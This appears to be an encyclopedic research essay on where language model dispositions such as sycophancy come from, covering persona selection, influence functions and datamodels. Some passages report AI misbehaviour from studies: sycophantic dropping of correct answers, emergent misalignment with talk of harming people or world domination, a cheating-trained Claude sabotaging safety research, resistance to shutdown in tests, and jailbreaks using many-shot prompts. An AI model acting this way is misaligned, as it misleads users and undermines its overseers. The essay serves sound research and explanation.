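# The diffuse statistical-prior account of language model dispositions

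## What the diffuse account claims, and what it competes with

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies turn such models into chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, which show broad traits. Most are helpful and polite, and many are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with their users more than the evidence warrants. One way to measure sycophancy is to let an assistant answer a question correctly and then object without giving a reason. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reviewed such tests and reported that chat models gave up a correct answer on 10 to 80 percent of the items, depending on the model and the wording.

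On the diffuse statistical-prior account, a model's broad traits come from very many small contributions spread over the whole training collection, or corpus, with no small set of documents responsible. If this is right, an engineer could not remove this habit by finding the texts that produced it, deleting them and training again. The habit would come from material throughout the corpus, which probably includes customer-service scripts, fan letters and long forum threads in which people thank each other for being right. The corpus also contains plenty of quarrels.

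The account concerns dispositions, meaning tendencies that appear across many unrelated prompts and that researchers measure as an average over those prompts. For example, whether a model backs down when users object is a disposition, but whether it can name the capital of Mongolia is not.

### From corpus to assistant

Training runs in stages, so explaining where a trait comes from partly means identifying when it arose. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout the corpus. The result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of the training text. A base model has no fixed character. It can continue a sermon as a preacher would and an online quarrel as either party would, and each character or type of author is called a persona.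 Before a prompt or further training narrows the choice, the model assigns some probability to every way of continuing a text, and these probabilities are the "statistical prior" in the account's name.

Even a base model can serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model write the assistant's turns. Askell and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen sample conversations before their model's input. The model's replies then depend heavily on its prior, meaning how people who answer questions tend to behave in the text it learned from.

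The later stages are shorter. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller selection of data, often including question-and-answer and reasoning text. Post-training then teaches the model to answer users as a persona called the Assistant. This stage usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, continues with preference training on pairs of a better and a worse reply, and may end with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

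Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations added about 4 billion tokens, less than one percent of the earlier total, and preference training used 270,000 pairs. That ratio is a poor guide to the effect of fine-tuning, though, because all the conversations train the model toward one character, while the web text trains it toward many different ones.

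### A position without a founding paper

Nobody has published the diffuse account as a single theory. Its pieces come from several places, and the closest thing to its central claim comes from attempts to measure influence, the estimated change in a model's output if one training example were added or removed. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that influence is spread over many sequences rather than being concentrated in a few. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls the influence "still diffuse" in its summary of that work, but adds that a small fraction of the data makes up most of it.

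*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) describes two extremes of how a model could draw on its training data. A few specific documents could contribute most of an answer, or a broad range of loosely related documents could each contribute a little to many different answers. The paper is about mathematical reasoning, and the diffuse account applies the second description to traits.

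Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining yields a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. They credit this idea to earlier writers, from Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 to the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by studying a model's internal activity. They found directions in that activity that correspond to traits, such as sycophancy, within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding those early directions to the finished assistant's activity still strengthened the traits. They conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. Such a direction shows that the model can represent and express a trait, but not that the model shows the trait by default.

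### Three claims in one word

These authors are not all asserting the same thing. "Diffuse" runs together three claims:

- (a) Many documents each contribute a little to the trait.
- (b) Many different subsets of the corpus would each be enough to produce it. This is redundancy.
- (c) The model infers the trait from general patterns, and no document contains a statement of it.

Each can hold without the other two, as three imaginary corpora show. All three produce a model that agrees with its users too much.

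The first corpus contains a million forum replies that open with "You're right", and the strength of the trait is proportional to their number, so deleting half of them halves the trait. Claim (a) is true of this corpus. Claim (b) is false because no half of the replies would produce the trait at full strength. Claim (c) is also false because the agreement is explicit in the text of the replies.

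The second corpus contains ten copies of a customer-service manual with the instruction never to contradict a customer, and any one copy is enough to produce the full trait. Now (b) holds, but ten documents are not many and the instruction is explicit. Measuring influence by removing one document at a time would give each copy a score of zero, because the other nine would still produce the trait, and the trait would appear to have no particular source.

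In the third corpus, one document describes AI assistants as a kind of hotel concierge, and another, about hotels, mentions that concierges never contradict a guest. The model combines the two, and the trait disappears if either document is removed. Only (c) is true in this case, and the trait's source is concentrated in two documents.

Real corpora presumably mix these cases, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, and the literature easily conflates them. The influence measurements bear on (a). The finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues fits (b) better, since a small part of the corpus was enough for a usable direction to form, and another small part of the same mixture would probably have worked as well. The idea that a model infers what kind of character an assistant must be belongs with (c).

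### The concentrated account and the post-training account

The obvious rival to the diffuse account is the concentrated account, which holds that a small, identifiable set of documents causes most of a trait. For assistants, the leading candidate is text about AI. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the assistant character began as a badly underspecified role, which models filled in partly from what people write about language models. Tice and colleagues tested a version of this idea. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about one percent of the training data, their base model chose the misaligned option in test scenarios 9 percent of the time, down from 45 percent.

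That is the strongest support for the concentrated account. It shows that a small, uniform body of text can shift a trait, but not that such a body produces the trait in an ordinary corpus. When the same team filtered out the AI-related text already in the corpus, their blocklist caught 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which is identifiable but not small. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus took a position between the two accounts, arguing that the text earlier language models have left on the web influences new models more than any particular discussion does.

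On the post-training account, pretraining supplies a capable and fairly neutral predictor, and the traits come from what developers do next. According to Yao and colleagues, this is the widely held view of sycophancy. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained on human approval learns to agree. In the purest form of the account, the Assistant would be "learned from scratch", in Marks and colleagues' words, with no connection to the characters in the corpus. They think the evidence from inside models contradicts this, though they grant that not everything in a post-trained model carries over from pretraining.

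Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in another comment on nostalgebraist's essay that post-training outweighs the influence of the corpus. He imagined a model with two personas, one good and one bad. More writing about AI misbehaviour in the corpus might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, roughly a factor of four. He argued that post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater, so the priors "get massively swamped". A reply in the discussion of *the void* objected that many different characters would behave equally well throughout post-training, and the corpus may determine which of them the model ends up with.

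Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about the cause of sycophancy. One blamed reinforcement learning. Another answered that published studies fairly consistently find sycophancy before reinforcement learning begins and find little increase from it. A third pointed to OpenAI's release of an unusually flattering model, which they attributed to reinforcement learning. They may all have been partly right, because Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model they tested already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model they tested.

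The post-training account also has different versions, depending on which part of post-training is held responsible. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares the data of the two main stages and finds that the supervised fine-tuning data is about as sycophantic, per example, as the preference data. A trait could also arise in post-training and still be diffuse, with its causes spread thinly over two million example conversations. The usual framing of the debate hides the fact that which stage a trait comes from and how widely its causes are spread are separate questions.

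The accounts differ most clearly on what happens when someone deletes documents from the pretraining corpus and retrains the model. Targeted removal deletes the documents that some method ranks as most responsible for the trait. For comparison, random removal deletes the same number of documents chosen at random.

| Account | Targeted removal of a small set | Random removal of as many |
|---|---|---|
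| Concentrated | Most of the trait goes | Almost no change |
| Diffuse, by many small contributions | A small loss, not far above random | A loss in line with the share deleted |
| Diffuse, by redundancy | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Post-training | Almost no change in the finished assistant | Almost no change in the finished assistant |

Three of the four accounts in the table predict that targeted removal will have less effect than hoped, so a weak result does not single out the diffuse account. It could also mean that the method picked the wrong documents, or that it found most copies of the right document but missed one. Distinguishing the post-training account from the others takes a different test, such as looking for the trait in the base model or changing the post-training data.

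### Birthdays and habits

The concentrated account is appealing partly because it is often close to correct about facts. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a person's birthday. A model can't work out an arbitrary date from the rest of the corpus, so it must have seen the date somewhere, perhaps on only one page. They derive from this that, after pretraining, a model's rate of false answers on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the matching pattern in a real model, where a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

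Ruis and colleagues saw the contrast when they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, for models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the reasoning questions they almost never found it there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The same documents also tended to influence answers to different reasoning questions of the same type, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure.

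Traits should resemble the reasoning questions more than the birthdays, partly because a trait is averaged over many prompts. If a trait is the average of scores on m prompts, a document's influence on the trait is the average of its influences on those scores. A document that shifts one score by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged shifts an average over 1,000 prompts by 0.0005. The page with the birthday on it therefore has little influence on the trait, because a document has to affect the scores on a great many prompts to matter.

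Averaging rules out documents with narrow effects, but the effect of a single document with broad influence, like the customer-service manual, would remain after averaging. So averaging makes a diffuse origin more plausible for traits than for facts, but doesn't establish it. Going from reasoning about slopes and equations to traits is also an extrapolation, since that kind of reasoning is not a trait.

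Factual answers can also depend partly on diffuse priors. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked with a set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in which, on average, only 2.5 state any given fact. Yet the training examples that most raised a model's confidence in a fact were often not the ones that state it. Many instead reinforced the model's priors about common names, common entities and the kind of relation in question. For example, a model might place a college in the United States partly because of a small diffuse prior, formed because so many of the colleges in its corpus are there.

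Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training data contain none, because a model that fits the distribution of text must guess wherever the facts have no pattern. A model can therefore acquire a trait, the readiness to state plausible falsehoods, from a corpus that contains no examples of it. This is one of the clearest theoretical examples of claim (c).

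### What could decide between the accounts

Theory of this sort can show that a diffuse origin is possible, and sometimes that it should be expected. Attribution methods estimate how evenly influence is spread across documents, which bears on claim (a). Adding or removing data and then retraining is the most direct test of cause and the only test of redundancy, but full pretraining runs take a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 hours. Measurements at successive checkpoints, as in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), can show whether a trait appears before or after post-training, but not which documents it came from. Comparing a model's opinions with those of the people who wrote the corpus tests whether the model reflects its sources as a whole. The spread of chatbot-written text across the web also provides a natural experiment,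 since models trained on older text had no AI assistant to imitate.

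## How predicting text could turn regularities of a whole corpus into a disposition

The theoretical case for the diffuse account starts with what helps a model predict text. A corpus has millions of authors who disagree, but most documents have a single author, who stays mostly consistent from one sentence to the next. A model that infers what kind of person is writing can therefore predict the rest of a document better than a model that doesn't.

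Andreas (2022) demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists beliefs held by its single author, without a label showing which type of author wrote it.

For simplicity, suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that an article opens with a proposition from A. A B author can't have written it. An A author was certain to open that way and a mixed author had an even chance, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the author is an A author rather than a mixed author. The probability that the next proposition also comes from A is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. A model that ignored authorship would put it at 1/2, because the two kinds of proposition are equally common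 across the encyclopedia. After five propositions from A in a row, the odds are 32 to 1. Training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next, so it favors keeping track of the author even though nobody has labelled the authors.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. When it generated new ones, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and the other 36 percent only with a mixed author. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by A authors, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. So the network represented the type of author and used that representation to generate text.

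Something similar happens with real text. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron's activity predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad, and forcing that neuron to an extreme value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews. Real models do this imperfectly. In one of Andreas's samples, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also had a mother who always made it for them as a child.

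### A mixture of personas

If a persona is a type of author, the argument fits in one formula:

p(y|x) = Σₖ p(k|x) p(y|x,k)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation and k is a persona. The term p(k|x) is the weight of persona k given the text so far, and p(y|x,k) is the probability that this persona would continue with y. By Bayes' rule, p(k|x) is proportional to p(k) p(x|k), so a persona gains weight when the text so far is text it would be likely to write. The starting weights p(k) are part of the statistical prior.

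The formula alone puts almost no constraint on a model, since one can split any probability distribution up this way. *R²A* (2026) uses the same form, with an integral in place of the sum, and notes that choosing a persona and acting it out need not be separate parts of the model. The substantive claim is that fine-tuning mostly changes the personas' weights and leaves each persona's behavior roughly as pretraining made it. If so, training a model on one behavior will change others too, because each persona comes with a set of behaviors.

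A base model can write the Assistant as a careful professional, a hurried amateur or a saboteur. Suppose developers fine-tune it on replies in which the Assistant slips a security hole into code without being asked.

| Persona | Starting weight | Chance of adding the hole | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Hurried amateur | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
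| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

Each persona's new weight is its old weight times its chance of adding the hole, divided by the sum of these products for all three personas. For the saboteur, the product is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the sum is 0.035, so the new weight is about 23 percent. Suppose that only the saboteur talks about wanting to harm people, and that it does so half the time when a user asks about its hopes for the future. The model's chance of giving such an answer starts at 0.5 percent and rises to 11 percent after one training example and 32 percent after two, even though the examples contain only code.

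If the prompts instead had the user ask for the security hole, each persona might comply 90 percent of the time. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 leaves their proportions unchanged, so the chance of a hostile answer would stay at 0.5 percent, even though the model had trained on the same code.

Actual training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps and doesn't compute Bayes' rule, so the example can at best predict the direction of an effect. But it also shows that the prior should matter most where the training examples don't distinguish between personas. If two personas would respond identically to every training example, no amount of training changes their relative weights. The model's behavior on matters where they differ then depends on the weights it got from the corpus. Hubinger's argument that post-training swamps the prior therefore works only for traits on which the training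 examples distinguish between personas.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus distinguished the model from the characters it writes, describing it as a simulator with no goals of its own that can produce characters, or simulacra, that appear to have any goals at all. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed this idea using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. They argue that the chatbot likewise has a distribution over characters rather than a single character, and that this distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

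Shanahan and colleagues used this to explain why the early Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others. Nearly all the characters who say "I" in text are humans who don't want to die, so a model that continues a humanlike dialogue may write pleas for survival without having any instinct to survive. But they were writing about base models, and they said it was unclear how reinforcement learning would affect this explanation.

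In *the void*, nostalgebraist applied the idea to finished assistants. The essay describes an underspecified role, which in terms of the formula leaves many personas with substantial weight, so the choice between them depends on the prior. In a follow-up comment, nostalgebraist made an exception for qualities that people chose early on, perhaps without much thought. Another commenter doubted that a model's final character is simply the one its developers described. For example, models sometimes resist being shut down in tests, but the assistant says it wouldn't resist when asked.

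Marks and colleagues turned these ideas into the persona selection model. It treats each post-training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so personas that would have given the desired reply gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution over personas, which a conversation can shift further. They use this to explain why a user can get a language model to obey harmful requests by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying them, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys. The persona selection model also allows post-training to teach new skills. For example, no character in the corpus knows how to write commands in the format that Anthropic's software tools require, so post-training has to teach the language model that the Assistant does.

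### Behavior that nobody trained for

Part of the evidence comes from slips in which models write as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward either remark, and people often write this way about themselves.

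Emotional language is a similar case. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards its expressions of distress or joy. This is weaker evidence than the blazer example, because training could reward emotional language indirectly, for instance if human raters like warm replies.

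In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. They broke off after "secret goal of" and let the model continue, and it wrote "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that particular goal. The result shows that the model draws on such writing when it is led to portray a villainous AI. It doesn't show that Claude is disposed to be one, because the opening words already implied that it had a secret goal.

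Evidence from inside models comes from features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to concepts. Tools that pick out features in a base model usually still work on the assistant made from it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict responds both to stories about characters in ethical dilemmas and to the model's own dilemmas. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a classifier can read emotional content from a base model's activity as accurately as from the tuned versions. A few features seem to be new in the assistant. They made up less than 1 percent of the total in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, and they often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's own emotions. Marks and colleagues also point out that inherited features may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

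### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic saw similar behavior when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, that model sabotaged safety research and talked of world domination.

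Training on harmless quirks also has broader effects. A model that Betley and colleagues trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. They trained another model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the murderous Terminator of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984.

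The remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to explicitly ask for the insecure code in the training prompts. The broad misalignment then does not appear. Anthropic found the same with cheating: when the prompts asked Claude to cheat, it no longer talked about world domination. The invented example predicts this, because a reply that every persona would give on request is no evidence about which persona is replying. A plainer explanation is that the training may have changed the model less, since a model that already follows instructions barely has to change to write bad code when asked.

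One reader of the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and don't know any better. If the model had stayed harmless after fine-tuning on such code, one could have said that the theory predicted this, because the model had become a bad programmer. The table above partly supports this objection, because the hurried amateur gains the most after one example.

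Marks replied that the security holes in the training data look deliberate, since they appear for no reason in the few lines the model had to fill in. Marks also replied that the theory predicts a rise in malicious answers relative to the original model, not that most answers will be malicious. In the table, the saboteur gains weight because its 80 percent chance of adding the hole is far above the average of 3.5 percent, however many amateurs there are. In practice, malicious answers remain fairly rare in these models. Marks is right about the direction of the effect, but nobody measured those probabilities in the corpus beforehand, so the experiments fit the theory without testing it much. As the critic conceded, the bird names are harder to explain away, because few people alive today use them.

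### What reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning can produce purposeful behavior without a corpus. Programs that started from random networks and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any human. Enough reinforcement learning might therefore give an assistant habits that no persona had.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to dominate anyway. The first is that post-training may teach little that is new. The evidence they cite for this is mixed, since language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pretraining data, but small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second is that a pretrained model can already write as almost any kind of agent, and adapting that ability is easier than building a new one. *preface to simulacra and simulators* adds that developers prompt a base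 model to play an assistant before reinforcement learning begins. The first replies that can be rewarded therefore come from a persona, though later ones may drift far from it.

They also describe how a goal could arise outside every persona. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different personality in response. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personalities cared about it. One reader suspected something like this of OpenAI's GPT-4o and thought the parasitic quality of some of its conversations had no precedent in the corpus. Another expected heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant itself until it no longer resembled any character in human writing.

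An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training does more than determine which character speaks in the Assistant's turn. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude had to do. Heads meant a task Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, while the base model typically gave the two about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote in the user's message.

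The other comes from *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which compares how much a persona prompt changes a model's answers before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but differences between genders shrank in all three tasks. This uneven pattern would be surprising if training had only moved weight between fixed personas, although such shifts could explain some of it.

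Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. They are not confident that personas are the whole explanation, or that personas will stay as important when post-training gets longer. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression was that the persona theory had not become a worse guide to behavior, though they had not measured this.

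### Does persona selection make the source diffuse?

The persona selection model explains why traits come in bundles. Whether their source is diffuse is a separate matter, because the formula is silent about which documents set the weights. Write wₖ for the weight of persona k and tₖ for how strongly that persona shows some trait. The model's overall level of the trait is T = Σₖ wₖtₖ, and a small change in the corpus changes it by approximately

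ΔT ≈ Σₖ tₖΔwₖ + Σₖ wₖΔtₖ

So a document can affect a trait by changing who the Assistant is likely to be (the Δw terms) or by changing how such a character behaves (the Δt terms). In the earlier hotel concierge example, the document that likened AI assistants to concierges worked in the first way, and the one about how concierges treat guests worked in the second.

The two kinds of influence can be spread very differently across the corpus. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A small, easily identified set of sentences determined what Pangolin was like, while the ability to write German came from all the German text in the corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*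 (2026) likewise finds that an assistant cites principles that appeared only in the synthetic documents in its pretraining data. Persona selection is therefore compatible with the concentrated account, at least when someone has written the documents for the purpose.

The evidence from ordinary corpora is mixed. The phrase "our ancestors" has about as diffuse a source as possible, since humans wrote nearly all of the corpus and any of them might use it. Bundles of traits also seem to need many documents, because a model can't learn from one author that people who sabotage code tend to be cruel in other ways. But a limited genre might teach that association, and one feature behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. To explain a chatbot that pleads for its life, Shanahan and colleagues point to both the human characters found throughout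 the corpus and the rogue machines of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Deleting science fiction would remove most of the rogue machines but few of the human characters.

The paperclip goal clearly belongs to a genre. So many people have retold the story that deleting any one version would probably change nothing. The versions are redundant in that sense, but a search for "paperclip" near "AI" would find a large share of them.

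## Additive datamodels: predictions as sums of training-data effects

To learn how a trait's causes are spread over a corpus, a researcher needs to predict what a model would do if part of the corpus were missing. A datamodel is a function that makes this prediction from a list of the training examples that were included. In the simplest kind, each example adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of what else the model trained on, so the prediction is a sum. The sizes of these amounts, or weights, show how evenly the examples contribute to the result.

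### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method on image classifiers. Their main test case was CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as one test photo of a dog.
2. Draw a random half of the training images and train a network from scratch on them.
3. Record the network's margin on the target, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means that the network got the image right.
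4. Repeat this many times with new random halves, and fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which images were present.

Let zᵢ be 1 if training image i was present and 0 if not. The datamodel is

g(z) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢzᵢ

and the fit chooses the weights θᵢ that minimize

(1/N) Σₛ (g(zₛ) − fₛ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

where N is the number of trained networks and fₛ is the margin of network s. The last term is an L1 penalty, which makes large weights costly and sets many small ones to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues added it because they didn't expect a prediction to depend on every training image. It helped a great deal. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a fit to 10,000 networks with it.

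They trained those 300,000 networks on half-size subsets, at about 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. The same networks can be used for every target, so they got a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. To check the predictions, they drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Pooling many target images, some much easier than others, raises that figure, but they also found a close linear relationship within single images.

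The datamodels also worked for subsets that were not random. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their apparent importance to a target, the predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96. This matters for questions about traits because anyone trying to remove a trait's sources will choose the documents deliberately.

### A few hundred images out of 50,000

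Although a datamodel sums effects over 50,000 training images, a prediction can depend heavily on a small fraction of them. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. Using 300 test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4 percent of the training set, was enough for about half of the test images, though they also give this figure as 250 or fewer. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. They confirmed by retraining that, for over 90 percent of the 300 test images, the networks then got the image wrong on average.

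Removing images at random has far less effect. The networks trained on a random half of the data, without the other 25,000 images, still classified about 90 percent of test images correctly.

The concentrated account predicts this pattern for traits, but here it appears for single answers. The 200 images are different for each target and tend to look like it. A flipped prediction also doesn't mean that the removed images accounted for most of the total effect. Removing them only had to push the margin below zero, which takes very little if the prediction was barely right.

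### Why a sum can be enough

Training a network takes hundreds of steps, each dependent on the ones before, so there is no obvious reason for the result to be a sum. Ilyas and colleagues said they had little justification for assuming that it would be. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation that does not depend on the details of neural networks.

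They write the output as a constant plus a term for each single example, each pair, each triple and so on. The best linear fit captures only the constant and the single-example terms. Let B₀ be the square of the constant, B₁ the total squared size of the single-example terms, B₂ that of the pair terms, and so on. The linear fit's error then depends on how large B₂, B₃ and so on are compared with the total.

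Their way of bounding them uses pairs of training sets. Draw a random half of the data. For each example, keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ and otherwise draw it again. Train on both sets and multiply the two outputs. A term that involves k examples contributes to the average product only when all k keep their status, so it shrinks by a factor of ρᵏ, and the average is

h(ρ) = B₀ + ρB₁ + ρ²B₂ + ρ³B₃ + …

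Dividing h(ρ) by the total of all the B's gives h̄, which is close to 1 when the output hardly depends on which half of the data the network was trained on. Every term that the linear fit misses is multiplied by ρ² or less in h(ρ), so the fit misses at most (1 − h̄)/(1 − ρ²) of the total. At ρ = 0.05, the two training sets overlap only slightly more than two independent halves would. If h̄ is still 0.95, the linear fit misses at most about 5 percent. Networks trained on different large samples of the same data tend to behave alike, so complicated interactions can contribute little to the output.

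Saunshi and colleagues estimated that the missed share was below 10 percent for almost half of 1,000 test images. The fit was worst for images on which the networks were undecided. This is partly because the total used to define the share includes the constant B₀. If networks are always confident about an image, the constant is large and the missed share is small, even if the datamodel explains none of the differences between training sets. Some of the good fits that the theorem explains are therefore good because the networks' outputs varied little between training sets.

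Whether effects add also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as more relevant examples are included. Near the top of the curve, removing one example changes almost nothing, but removing many can bring the probability close to zero, so the individual effects don't add up to the joint effect. Saunshi and colleagues show that the curve becomes a straight line and the effects add exactly if one instead measures the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues used behaves much like log-odds. Researchers often report traits as rates, such as how often a model drops a correct answer, and a rate levels off near 0 and 100 percent as a probability does.

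### Additive predictions for language models

Nobody could repeat the original procedure on a large language model, because it would take too much computation. Training the 300,000 image networks took about 1,400 processor-hours in total. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took 20,000 processor-hours, so 300,000 such runs would take 6 billion processor-hours.

Later work mostly estimates the weights from a single training run, usually with an influence function, which calculates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly less. Adding up these changes predicts the effect of removing a group of examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates them exactly by differentiating backward through every step of training, where earlier methods used approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on instruction data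 and predicted its loss on multiple-choice exam questions (the loss is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability). The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the losses measured after retraining without a random 1 percent of the data. Two widely used approximations did no better than guessing on this task.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reports even closer predictions for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. The correlation was 0.995 with 1 percent of the passages removed and 0.996 with 5 percent removed. For an image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the same method reached 0.91 and 0.78. *Bergson* (2026), from a third group, reports that its software achieved scores comparable to those of Ilyas and Engstrom when the group fine-tuned GPT-2 and checked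 the predictions against 400 retrained models.

These results are impressive, but they are for an easy version of the problem. The story model took only 256 small training steps from a fixed starting point, so it had little opportunity to change much, and small changes are usually close to linear. Ilyas and Engstrom found that their predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20 percent. Their method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data have proportionate effects, and standard training often isn't. The simplest workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, which leaves the data from those steps out of the analysis. All three groups predicted the loss on particular texts or questions rather than a trait.

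The experiments also held fixed every source of chance in training, such as the order of the examples. Without this, two runs on identical data differ, and even a perfect datamodel can't predict the difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the measured correlation. Let c be the correlation with the average result over many runs, R the number of runs averaged for each subset, and v the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. The measured correlation is then

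c / √(1 + v/R)

The estimated v for CIFAR-10 is 3.43, so even a perfect datamodel would score only 0.48 against single runs and 0.77 against averages of five runs. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the estimate is 0.39 and the limits are 0.85 and 0.96. A low score may therefore reflect noisy training rather than effects that fail to add.

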